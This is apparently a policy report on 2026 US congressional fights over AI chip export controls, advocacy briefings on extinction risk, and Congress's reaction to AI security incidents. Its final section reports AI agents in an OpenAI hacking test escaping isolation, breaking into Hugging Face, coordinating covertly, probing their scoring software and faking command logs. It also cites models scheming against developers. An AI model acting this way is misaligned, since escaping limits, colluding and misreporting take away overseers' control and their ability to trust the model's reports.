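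The H200 policy was slow to produce the sales Nvidia wanted. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region between August and October.

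Nvidia and other companies in an industry group also objected to the bills on the grounds that tracking chips was untested and might be impossible. Then, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use its software, which can report where its chips are. That undercuts the claim that tracking might be impossible, although tracking customers who cooperate is easier than catching smugglers who tamper with the equipment.

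### The 2026 bills

Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would require a licence to export powerful AI chips to China, Russia and other "countries of concern", and would ban sales of the most powerful chips to those countries. In the version introduced in the House, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January.

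Sacks opposed it as a restriction on the president. Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, said it handed "veto power" to Congress. She overstated Congress's power, because the president can veto a joint resolution. Mast dismissed the criticism as Nvidia's talking points, but his accusation is not evidence that the company organised it. He also said the approved text drew partly on technical help from the administration, so not everyone there was trying to stop the bill.

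The Chip Security Act, from Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, addresses smuggling by requiring a way to check the location of exported chips. By July the committee had approved versions of both bills and of the MATCH Act, and all three were in the Senate manager's amendment. *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, reports that the technology industry strongly opposed all three. The Senate version cut the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. It would still allow sales of less advanced chips if the Commerce Department certified, among other things, that the sales wouldn't reduce the American supply.

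The defense bill then stalled when a Senate vote to open debate on it failed, 50 to 46, on 14 July, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*. Democrats objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost. The House passed its own version 219 to 206 on 22 July, MeriTalk reported, but it had no comparable chip limits. The three measures were still only in a proposed amendment in late November, and neither chamber had passed them as part of a defense bill, although the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes them as already part of the Senate's bill.

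### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Nine days later, Huang resigned after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer. US officials accuse the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies (Reuters, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*, The Straits Times). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump pressed it to. Investigators also suspected Megaspeed of smuggling chips to China, which was more relevant to Congress.

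House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip limits to the final defense bill. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) describes senators of both parties attacking his judgment.

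Shortly before the hearing began, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, approved adding all three bills to the final text. Eastland's sources said that his was the last approval needed and that the bills had changed little. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the text and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland describes the agreed provisions as follows:

| Bill | What the agreed version would do |
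|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres |
| Chip Security Act | Direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Start with negotiations with allies, then apply US controls to foreign makers of chipmaking equipment, which would need permission to service restricted machines |

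The length of the chip ban is uncertain until the text is published. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the updated AI OVERWATCH Act would make the ban permanent. Eastland later put it at 18 months, which seems more likely because it also matches the manager's amendment.

The defense bill will probably pass, as it usually does. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in it because he wants more defense spending and money for the Iran war. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass as high as 65 percent, but he is an advocate and was guessing before news of the leaders' agreement came out.

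### Why access helped less in 2026

Huang still had access to the president. He testified that Trump called him twice after his resignation, and Trump lobbied the board to bring him back. Earlier in the year, Warren, an opponent, complained in a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee that Huang had time for a private dinner with Senate Republicans but not for a public hearing. Private meetings with Republicans were less useful once Democrats were about to take over both chambers, and Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists before Huang testified.

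The new bills also conflicted less with what Trump wanted. The GAIN AI Act threatened chip sales that his administration was trying to arrange. Banks said the AI OVERWATCH Act would write Trump's own restrictions into law, and Trump has repeatedly said that China shouldn't get Blackwells. The White House added language on overseas data centres, although it did not endorse the bill. Nvidia could no longer count on the administration to help it remove the provision.

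The November controversy also helped the bills, but they had broad support in committee and a place in the manager's amendment months before it began. Still, the GAIN AI Act got further in 2025 by passing the Senate, and leaders dropped it anyway. The controversy probably helped most in the final negotiations, where leaders could no longer remove the chip limits without people noticing. Jeffries could also have brought the bills back in January, which made delay less useful to Nvidia.

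### Chip controls and extinction risk

Advocates of action on extinction risk can't expect the same reception as supporters of chip controls. A member of Congress can support chip controls without believing that people might lose control of AI, because the danger those controls address is a rival army with better technology. A bill on loss of control would mainly restrict American developers, so its opponents can argue that it would help China.

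A bill that made developers delay or stop a dangerous model would likely meet wider industry resistance than export limits do. Export limits cost Nvidia sales, but American frontier developers can gain from them because their Chinese competitors get fewer chips. Anthropic supports export controls. The bill would impose costs on the developers themselves, including some that welcomed the limits on Nvidia.

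Even if all three bills become law, their effect on extinction risk is uncertain. They would slow Chinese developers but wouldn't limit what American developers build. A longer American lead could reduce the risk if it let companies be more careful, but it would offer little protection if they used the lead to move faster or if one of them lost control of its own model. Location tracking could help with a future agreement to limit AI training, but it wouldn't show what a chip is computing.

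Banks's method may be more useful to advocates than his argument about China. After losing in 2025, he came back with a bill that fitted the president's stated policy, and he had the text ready when the controversy gave leaders a reason to act. Advocates of a law on loss of control would find this harder, because Trump's main policy on frontier safety is a voluntary accord.

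## Advocates who brief congressional offices on extinction risk

Most members who back chip controls were already worried about China. Far fewer had thought about people losing control of AI, so since 2023 some advocates have gone from office to office to explain the risk. They have held hundreds of meetings, and more members now talk about the danger in public, but it is hard to show that the meetings are the reason.

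### Four efforts compared

The figures in this table come from the advocates themselves.

| Effort | Contacts | Method | Request | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advocate, May and June 2023 | 50 to 70 meetings with staffers | Meetings | General ideas for regulation | Offices gave AI more thought |
| PauseAI US, since 2024 | 16 congressional offices in the first months, later over 100 meetings including state officials | Meetings, plus local volunteer groups | A treaty to pause AI development | Offices more receptive than expected |
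| Center for AI Policy, closed in 2025 | Over 406 meetings with staffers in two years | Meetings, events, model bills | Licences for frontier models, plus smaller bills | Edits to three draft bills |
| ControlAI, since mid-2025 | Over 100 briefings, or over 100 people briefed | Briefings, plus over 195,000 messages from constituents | A global ban on superintelligence | No count of US supporters |

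The advocate who worked alone in 2023 found that staffers were curious about AI and had no settled views on it. Many asked for draft legislation. The advocate thought the meetings mainly put the subject on offices' internal priority lists. That is a modest result, because those lists are long and staffers are polite to nearly all visitors.

The Center for AI Policy wrote model bills of the kind staffers had been asking for. Its main bill would have required licences for frontier models, had independent auditors evaluate them, and given the government emergency powers. It also drafted easier bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and safety planning. Eight events on Capitol Hill reached more than 150 staffers. At another event, researchers demonstrated dangerous AI behaviour to guests including Representative Bill Foster.

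The center's best evidence of influence is that three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. One edit gave a safety office more powers, and another protected safety officials' funding. The center didn't identify the bills, so outsiders can't check this claim. The center also endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, who later wrote to AI company executives about their safety commitments in language similar to the center's candidate questionnaire. Kean had pledged to make AI safety a priority before the endorsement, so he may have needed little persuading.

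PauseAI US sent Felix De Simone, who had previously lobbied state legislatures on clean energy and pesticides, to Washington. He met with both parties, focusing on members of the committees that handle science and technology. Many offices told him they had never heard of loss of control over AI. He reported that he occasionally found an office open to the idea of a pause, but he named no member who had endorsed one.

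ControlAI says in one place that it has briefed more than 100 members and staff in the US, and in another that it has given more than 100 briefings. Those numbers could be quite different, since several people can attend one briefing, and neither shows how many members took part. *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI's home page as of August 2026, lists more than 125 supporters among UK lawmakers and more than 30 in Canada, but gives no such number for the US. Since ControlAI advertises those two totals, it would probably advertise a US one if it were impressive, although it may not have asked members of Congress to sign the same kind of statement.

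### Members who took a public position

None of the four has published a list of members who took a position after a briefing. The closest substitute is *What Washington Says About AGI*, which used one AI model to search for every member's statements on AI and another to score them. The search found nothing substantial from 151 members. About 20 appeared to take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work). The author checked those members' quotations by hand. Seven of them seemed worried mainly about losing a race with China. Of the other 14 or so, nine are Democrats, four are Republicans and one, Bernie Sanders, is an independent.

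The list doesn't record who had been briefed, and several members on it needed no briefing. Representative Brad Sherman of California warned about machines more intelligent than people in a speech in 2007, long before any of these groups existed. Foster is a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s. Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. Advocates seek out members like these, so a record of meetings with them would look like evidence of persuasion even if the meetings had changed nobody's mind.

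A better example is the public testimony on superintelligence that Mark Beall, who leads lobbying for the AI Policy Network, gave to a House committee. Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, responded that his testimony made clear superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats, and asked whether any country's loss of control could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many committee members, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Both remarks responded directly to an advocate's testimony, which can't be said of most statements on the list, but they don't show whether the effect lasted.

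By September 2026 dozens of members of Congress were promoting AI proposals. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* links the rise in concern that week to a public warning from a researcher who had just left Anthropic. A policy adviser quoted in the article said the warning was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. Earlier briefings may have prepared some offices to take it seriously, but any claim that briefings led to positions taken that month has to separate their effect from that of the warning, which drew much more attention.

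### ControlAI's campaign in the UK

Leticia García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is the fullest record of this kind of work. It describes the campaign she runs for ControlAI in Britain. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. Members of the House of Commons made up 42 percent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent. She and her colleagues began with no contacts in Parliament.

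They asked each parliamentarian to support a short statement. According to the statement, Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads want the risk of extinction treated as a global priority, and superintelligence would endanger national and global security. Those who sign it ask the government to deliver on its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. Staffers and members told ControlAI at first that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 legislators had signed by February 2026.

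The first ten supporters were the hardest to recruit, because nobody wanted to go first. Support then grew steadily with each round of briefings until it reached 40 or 50. After that it grew faster, as supporters introduced colleagues and more constituents wrote in. García Martínez's earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, published under the username leticiagarcia (2025), allows a rough check of this account. In May 2025 about one in three of the 70 or so parliamentarians she had met, or about 25, supported the campaign. Over the following nine months she briefed some 55 more and the campaign gained at least 75 supporters, so some must have signed well after their briefing, or without one from her. This fits her account of support spreading between colleagues.

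The faster growth doesn't seem to have lasted. The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025 and had more than 125 in August 2026, so it gained roughly 25 in eight months. ControlAI may have put its effort elsewhere, since by then it was asking parliamentarians to support a ban on superintelligence. But the slowdown is a reason not to expect a campaign to keep accelerating once it has 50 supporters. The UK's legislatures have well over 1,500 members, so fewer than one in ten has signed.

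García Martínez says it also helped that sexualised deepfakes made AI's harms harder for parliamentarians to ignore and that the technology was visibly improving. The briefings surely produced some of the signatures, because few people sign a statement they have never seen. But without a comparison group of similar legislators who were never briefed, it is unclear whether the briefings led anyone to do something politically riskier, such as oppose their own party. García Martínez reports debates, questions to ministers and newspaper articles, but no new law.

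### How much would transfer to Congress

Many congressional offices, like British parliamentarians, knew little about AI. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who met a representative unaware that people can't simply read how a language model works, and a district office director who asked what a data centre was. In London, cold emails got more replies than she expected, and she found that a legislator's background affected a meeting more than party did. If that holds in Washington, a basic briefing should be useful there too.

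The clearest difference is access, since nine in ten of her briefings reached a parliamentarian, while an advocate in Washington usually meets a legislative assistant. A convinced staffer still has to repeat the argument to a busy member, perhaps weeks later and in two sentences. An American group that has given 100 briefings has therefore probably reached far fewer than 100 members.

Signing is also riskier in Congress. More than a third of the British briefings went to members of the House of Lords, who don't face elections, and the statement asked the government only to keep a promise. President Trump has instead encouraged companies to police themselves, so a Republican who asks for binding rules disagrees with the party's leader. British law limits campaign spending, while American super PACs can spend unlimited amounts to oppose a member of Congress. García Martínez mentions this money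 as a reason for more advocacy in the United States, but it is also a reason to expect a success rate lower than one in three.

### A briefing from first email to follow-up

Advocates usually start by writing to an office that has never heard of them. At first leticiagarcia looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so she wrote to many more and followed up repeatedly. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her for the reminder. Most attempts that fail at this stage simply get no reply. A randomised experiment showed that congressional offices give donors better access, so an advocate without money may get a junior staffer or no meeting. Advocates can also end up meeting the wrong office, where the member sits on no committee that handles AI and doesn't want to lead on it.

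In a meeting, an advocate has to explain a strange idea quickly. leticiagarcia advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and an unknown campaigner has little authority to answer. She hands over the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* with its list of signatories, then explains why the signatories might be worried. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they train an AI model on large amounts of data and cannot fully explain what it has learned. Parliamentarians were often surprised to learn that a model can deceive its users without anyone having programmed it to. As an example, she cites a 2024 study in which Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models, found that frontier models sometimes schemed against their developers' intentions.

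She then points out that engineers must show that a bridge or an aircraft is safe before the public uses it, and argues that AI developers should have to do the same. The argument is easy to follow, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why AI is less dangerous than a bridge or why the rules for bridges are too strict. One weakness of the comparison is that engineers know how to test a bridge, but nobody has an agreed way to prove that a superintelligent system is safe. Requiring that proof might amount to a ban, and an advocate who wants a ban should probably admit this before a staffer works it out.

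Explanations often fail because they are too long or assume too much. The Center for AI Policy estimated that a congressional staffer has about half an hour a year for each policy proposal. It assumed 3,000 working hours a year, split evenly among six policy areas with 20 topics each and 25 proposals per topic. That leaves one hour per proposal, and interruptions take about half of it. The inputs are guesses, and staffers don't divide their time evenly. Still, a staffer who can't repeat the argument after half an hour is unlikely to study it later.

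The next part of the meeting is mostly questions. People often suspect that company executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. leticiagarcia replies that university scientists say the same thing, and that some employees risked giving up valuable shares to speak out. When one parliamentarian thought a company's board would stop any dangerous project, leticiagarcia asked whether boards always prevent harm. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. That view is harder to believe now than it was in 2025, because AI agents have since spent a year breaking into companies' systems.

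American offices also ask about China. De Simone answers that superintelligence would be more like a "doomsday device" than a weapon, since it could kill everyone whichever country built it. He adds that governments could verify compliance with a treaty by tracking chips and detecting large training runs. The doomsday comparison works only if the listener already accepts that nobody could control such a system, because someone who thinks the United States could control it will still want to build it first.

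The advocate should then ask for something a single legislator can do. A parliamentarian once interrupted García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask what that might be, and she now raises it much earlier. A member of Congress can co-sponsor a bill, sign a letter or question a witness, but cannot negotiate the treaty that PauseAI US wants, so the group's lobbyist has to ask for a smaller step, such as a resolution. ControlAI has done this by endorsing Rep. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act in his office's announcement, although the bill falls well short of the global ban the group wants.

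Advocates can ask an office for too little as well as too much. A member may co-sponsor a bill that won't advance and do nothing more, while the advocate counts them as a supporter. Offices that are already writing a bill can use more specific help. Semafor reported in September 2026 that frontier developers and advocacy groups were commenting on a draft from Senators Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune about biological and nuclear threats. An advocate at that stage needs a view on a particular clause. Nat Purser's organisation, for example, wants audits for every frontier developer, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

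After the meeting, the advocate sends whatever the office asked for, checks on the request and asks who else might be interested. leticiagarcia ignores compliments and looks for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague or an offer to host an event. Advocates who don't look for such actions can mistake politeness for support. Follow-up also fails when the advocate or the staffer changes jobs, as congressional staffers often do. The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings built relationships that were meant to help when Congress was ready to act. The center closed about a year before the incidents of summer 2026, when those relationships would have been most useful.

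### Whether to say "extinction"

Advocates disagree about how openly to discuss extinction risk. García Martínez argues for stating it plainly. She thinks a group that changes its message for each audience will lose people's trust, and that a legislator who has heard only a softened version can't help with the real problem. Her best evidence is the UK signatures, because experienced people predicted there would be none. She was willing to ignore early advice on this point because the word mattered to her and only a few people had objected.

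The signatures on ControlAI's statement don't quite prove that the legislators themselves worry about extinction. The statement reports that experts consider preventing extinction a priority, so a legislator can sign it without personally predicting anything. It also calls for regulation, which many people want for other reasons. ControlAI didn't test a version without the word "extinction", so it's unclear whether the word raised or lowered the number of signatures.

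The advocate who visited staffers in 2023 took a softer approach, listing loss of control among other dangers without stressing it. The advocate later came to think that sudden jumps in AI's abilities, and AI that can do AI research, deserved more emphasis. De Simone talks about extinction but calls a pause "pro-safe innovation" so that it sounds less hostile to technology. PauseAI's guide likewise starts from the concerns of the member of Congress.

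Members raise other subjects when given the chance. According to an account published by Rep. Min's office, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona asked at a House roundtable on AI earlier in 2026 about its use in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and the climate. In September she was among the first sponsors of a House bill to ban superintelligence, and in November she called for a ban and a pause on the first day of the new Congress, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It isn't known whether any advocate briefed her, but her case suggests that a member can start with more familiar worries and later support a ban.

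In 2025, Marsha Blackburn briefly accepted a compromise on state AI laws that protected children and performers but left out catastrophic risk. A member recruited through concern for children may settle for a law about children, such as a rule about chatbots and teenagers, which might do nothing about a system that nobody can switch off. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk, told the Washington Examiner in *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* that Congress should regulate commercial products such as ChatGPT and, separately, deal with superintelligence.

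Cyberattacks are a better starting point than children or jobs because a company that secures its models and can shut them down is better protected against both hackers and a model that acts on its own. An advocate can begin with an attack that has already happened, say that some scientists fear something much worse, and ask for a measure that would help with both. This is probably the best approach for most congressional meetings, though it builds support for a complete ban less directly than ControlAI's method.

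Experiments on the public give some support to speaking plainly about extinction risk. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias, which still concerned them much more. But being worried is different from supporting a bill, and no published experiment appears to have compared how these messages affect congressional offices.

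### Messages from constituents

ControlAI also tries to reach members through voters. Its 195,000 messages average about 365 for each of the 535 voting members. Far fewer than 195,000 people may have sent them, because one person can write to a representative and two senators. A House district has about 760,000 residents, so most offices would notice the messages but feel little pressure.

There is good evidence that contact from constituents can change votes in state legislatures. Daniel Bergan ran an experiment, published in 2009, during a campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire. Supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of legislators, who then voted for the bill more often than those who received no emails. Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar experiment, published in 2015, using phone calls about an anti-bullying bill in Michigan. The calls raised the chance that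 a legislator would vote for the bill by about 12 percentage points.

For a 2011 study, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave randomly chosen legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Congressional staffers often misjudge public opinion, and district polls about AI might correct them. ControlAI already uses a YouGov poll in its British briefings. In that poll, 87 percent of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. But the poll was national, and ControlAI helped to design it.

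The effects would probably be smaller in Congress. State legislators often have little or no staff and read much of their own mail, and they hear from far fewer people. All three experiments also concerned a measure about to get a vote, while most AI safety bills are still in committee, where a message can usually win a co-sponsorship at most. Party leaders and national donors put more pressure on a member of Congress than on a legislator in New Hampshire.

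In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, staffers have consistently said that individual letters and visits influence an undecided member more than identical form emails do. Many offices just count form emails and send a standard reply. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* gives callers a script supplied by ControlAI, with blanks for their name and city. A scripted call takes more effort than a form email and makes one specific request, co-sponsorship of a numbered bill. A caller who adds a personal reason, such as a job at a hospital that hackers attacked, would probably make a stronger impression.

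### Money for advocacy or research

Many advocates think their work is badly underfunded. García Martínez cites a 2025 estimate that three people research American AI policy for every one who promotes policy ideas to policymakers. The argument for more advocates is that policy ideas need someone to promote them. Companies will adopt a cheap way to make models more reliable because it benefits them, but they have a strong incentive to resist a law that delays their products, however good the research behind it. García Martínez agrees that advocacy urgently needs more money, though she cares less about the exact ratio of researchers to advocates.

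A rough estimate from 2025 puts direct advocacy at 2.5 percent of all spending on AI safety, or about $20 million of $800 million a year, with a plausible range from 1 to 15 percent. The figure is uncertain because many grants are private and some people count a policy report as advocacy if its author takes it to Congress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together will likely report close to $20 million for federal lobbying in 2026, but the advocates' money also has to pay for work on state and foreign governments. Meta alone spent more than $20 million on federal lobbying in 2025. The estimate predates the large sums that both sides put into the 2026 elections.

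Advocacy's low share of funding doesn't prove that the next dollar should go to it. Funders worry that a clumsy group could make AI safety a partisan cause, or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. They also fear that a weak advocate will exhaust a staffer's patience before a better one arrives. A failed research project, by contrast, mostly wastes its own budget. Advocates reply that one good meeting makes the next easier to get, and cite Foster, who went to more AI safety events after the Center for AI Policy's demonstration. But he was already one of the best-informed members, so his example is weak evidence of how an ordinary office would respond.

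Tax law is another obstacle, because gifts to nonprofits that can lobby without limit aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations can't easily make them. Grantmakers also tend to come from research and may find a paper easier to judge than a relationship with a staffer.

The Center for AI Policy's closure is weak evidence of this neglect, though it is often cited as an example. The center ran out of money after hiring too fast and losing two members of its founding team, and several people who knew the funders blamed those problems more than any dislike of advocacy. Its staff couldn't say how much effect it had had. The case for more funding is strongest for work that few others were doing in 2025, especially drafting strong bills and training new advocates. It is weaker for adding meetings, since nobody knows what the first several hundred achieved.

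A funder could test fairly cheaply whether briefings change what members do, by paying a group to approach 200 offices in random order. Researchers would compare the first 100 offices with the other 100 before the second half had their briefings. This scale is realistic, since the experiment on donors' access used 191 offices. Few members in either group would co-sponsor a bill on extinction risk, so the researchers would also need to count smaller actions, such as asking a question at a hearing or requesting bill text.

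## Congress after the AI security incidents of 2026

The AI security incidents of 2026 changed what members of Congress said and proposed much faster than they changed the law. Before that summer, advocates who briefed congressional offices had to describe a danger that hardly anyone had seen. Even Ted Lieu, one of the best-informed members, said in 2024 that he needed to know what the harm was before he would legislate. In July 2026 advocates got incidents they could point to, and by September members of both parties were demanding action.

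The best-known incident began when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also used exposed login details to enter accounts on four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main purpose seems to have been to learn how the software that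 scored them worked. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents faked records of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and Meta made a similar disclosure.

These incidents came nowhere near causing human extinction. OpenAI had told the agents to attempt advanced hacking, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, work together or hide what they were doing. Advocates had warned congressional offices about that kind of behaviour for years, mostly with evidence from laboratory experiments.

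### The response from July to September

Democrats reacted first. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar of Texas led 18 members in asking House Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026)). As The Next Web pointed out, Democrats were in the minority and couldn't call a hearing or issue a subpoena themselves. In June Johnson had met one of the proposed witnesses, Sam Altman, who was in Washington asking Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring approval for models. Johnson called their meeting very good and productive.

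On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican whose subcommittee oversees disaster management, sent OpenAI's Sam Altman a letter opening an investigation. He asked 16 detailed questions and wanted answers and internal documents by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had kept testing after it detected rogue behaviour, and complained that the company had redacted important details about the main model involved. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

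It isn't clear how much OpenAI knew at the time. Hawley accused the company of knowing that its agents were misbehaving. A week later, a group of House members wrote that OpenAI had taken about a week to notice the break-in. Both could be true if the company saw some of the misbehaviour but missed the attack. The METR assessment didn't determine when OpenAI found out, so this was a sensible question for an investigation.

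The day before Hawley's letter, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. According to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, he wrote on X that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, and that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Other insiders gave similar warnings that week.

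On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should develop frontier models more slowly to leave time for safety measures and independent evaluations. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, a consensus that WLRN called rare. But they may not have wanted the same law, or any law. Altman had opposed mandatory approvals three months earlier, and the Associated Press reported in December that it was still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

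On 15 September seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House wrote to Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Don Beyer of Virginia led the letter, and the signers included Lieu and Jay Obernolte. The ten members asked the House to immediately take up legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency, and described the incidents as "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". They argued that Congress couldn't rely on companies to choose which incidents to report, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

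Obernolte's signature is the most interesting because he had mocked fears of "evil robots" in 2024. It doesn't show that he now feared extinction, since the letter focused on critical infrastructure and the financial system, and he already wanted the House to pass his own AI bill.

The next day Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass by unanimous consent a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to build in a "kill switch" controlled by the companies, not the government. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, which was enough to stop it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to put a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*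 (2026).

Paul has often objected to federal mandates, so his objection can be explained without AI company influence. Kennedy's attempt was also unlikely to succeed. He had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably in the weeks after them.

### Opposition from Johnson and Trump

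Johnson controlled the House schedule, so his opinion mattered more than those of the ten members who wrote to him. He told CNN on 13 September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people developing frontier AI, and that any regulation had to be a partnership with the companies, Common Dreams reported. Two days later he said the fear that AI would wipe out humanity was overstated. He said companies could slow down without the government if they wanted to, but that a ban on AI development would give China the lead.

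Some of the people Johnson considered better qualified had just told him that development was going too fast. He deferred to them on how to write rules but not on how dangerous the technology was. If he had simply been repeating what companies told him, he would have had some reason to change his position when Altman and Amodei changed theirs, so that explanation is less likely. His views fit the lighter regulation that Altman had requested in June, but Johnson's party and president already preferred lighter regulation.

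Telling companies to slow down voluntarily is also a problem because a company that slows alone may lose customers and researchers to a competitor that doesn't. Coxon complained about this competition, which is the usual argument for a law that binds every developer at once. Johnson would presumably reply that Chinese developers are competitors too, and an American law wouldn't bind them.

President Trump went further than Johnson on 14 September, calling the fear that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also argued against new rules on the grounds that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and that restrictions could help China. He said he distrusted industry leaders who asked for regulation that could bankrupt them. According to the Associated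 Press, he also sees the industry as a driver of the stock market.

His claim about existing powers is partly right. The Commerce Department had used one of them against Anthropic's models in June, and the administration also runs a voluntary pre-release review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409. But the government can have power over a company without having a clear rule for when to use it. In August Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats asked how officials decide whether a model threatens national security, and complained that oversight had been unpredictable (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). Companies might also prefer a predictable rule, though they would have less chance of persuading officials not to apply it.

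Republican senators did not all agree with Trump. Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to draft its own rules first, some of which Congress could then put into law. Hawley said he was glad the administration tested models informally and wanted a law to make sure the testing continued. John Thune, the majority leader, wasn't sure his bill with Amy Klobuchar would make any progress. According to several senators quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Republicans didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay.

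That week was the House's last before a recess that would run until after the elections, and Johnson started the recess a day early by cancelling Thursday's votes. The extra day would not have produced a law, because no bill had enough support. The recess itself did more damage, because members went home to campaign about three weeks after METR's findings came out.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It asks companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety, and it leaves open the possibility of regulation later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the White House's new SI ("Super Intelligence") Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external auditors.

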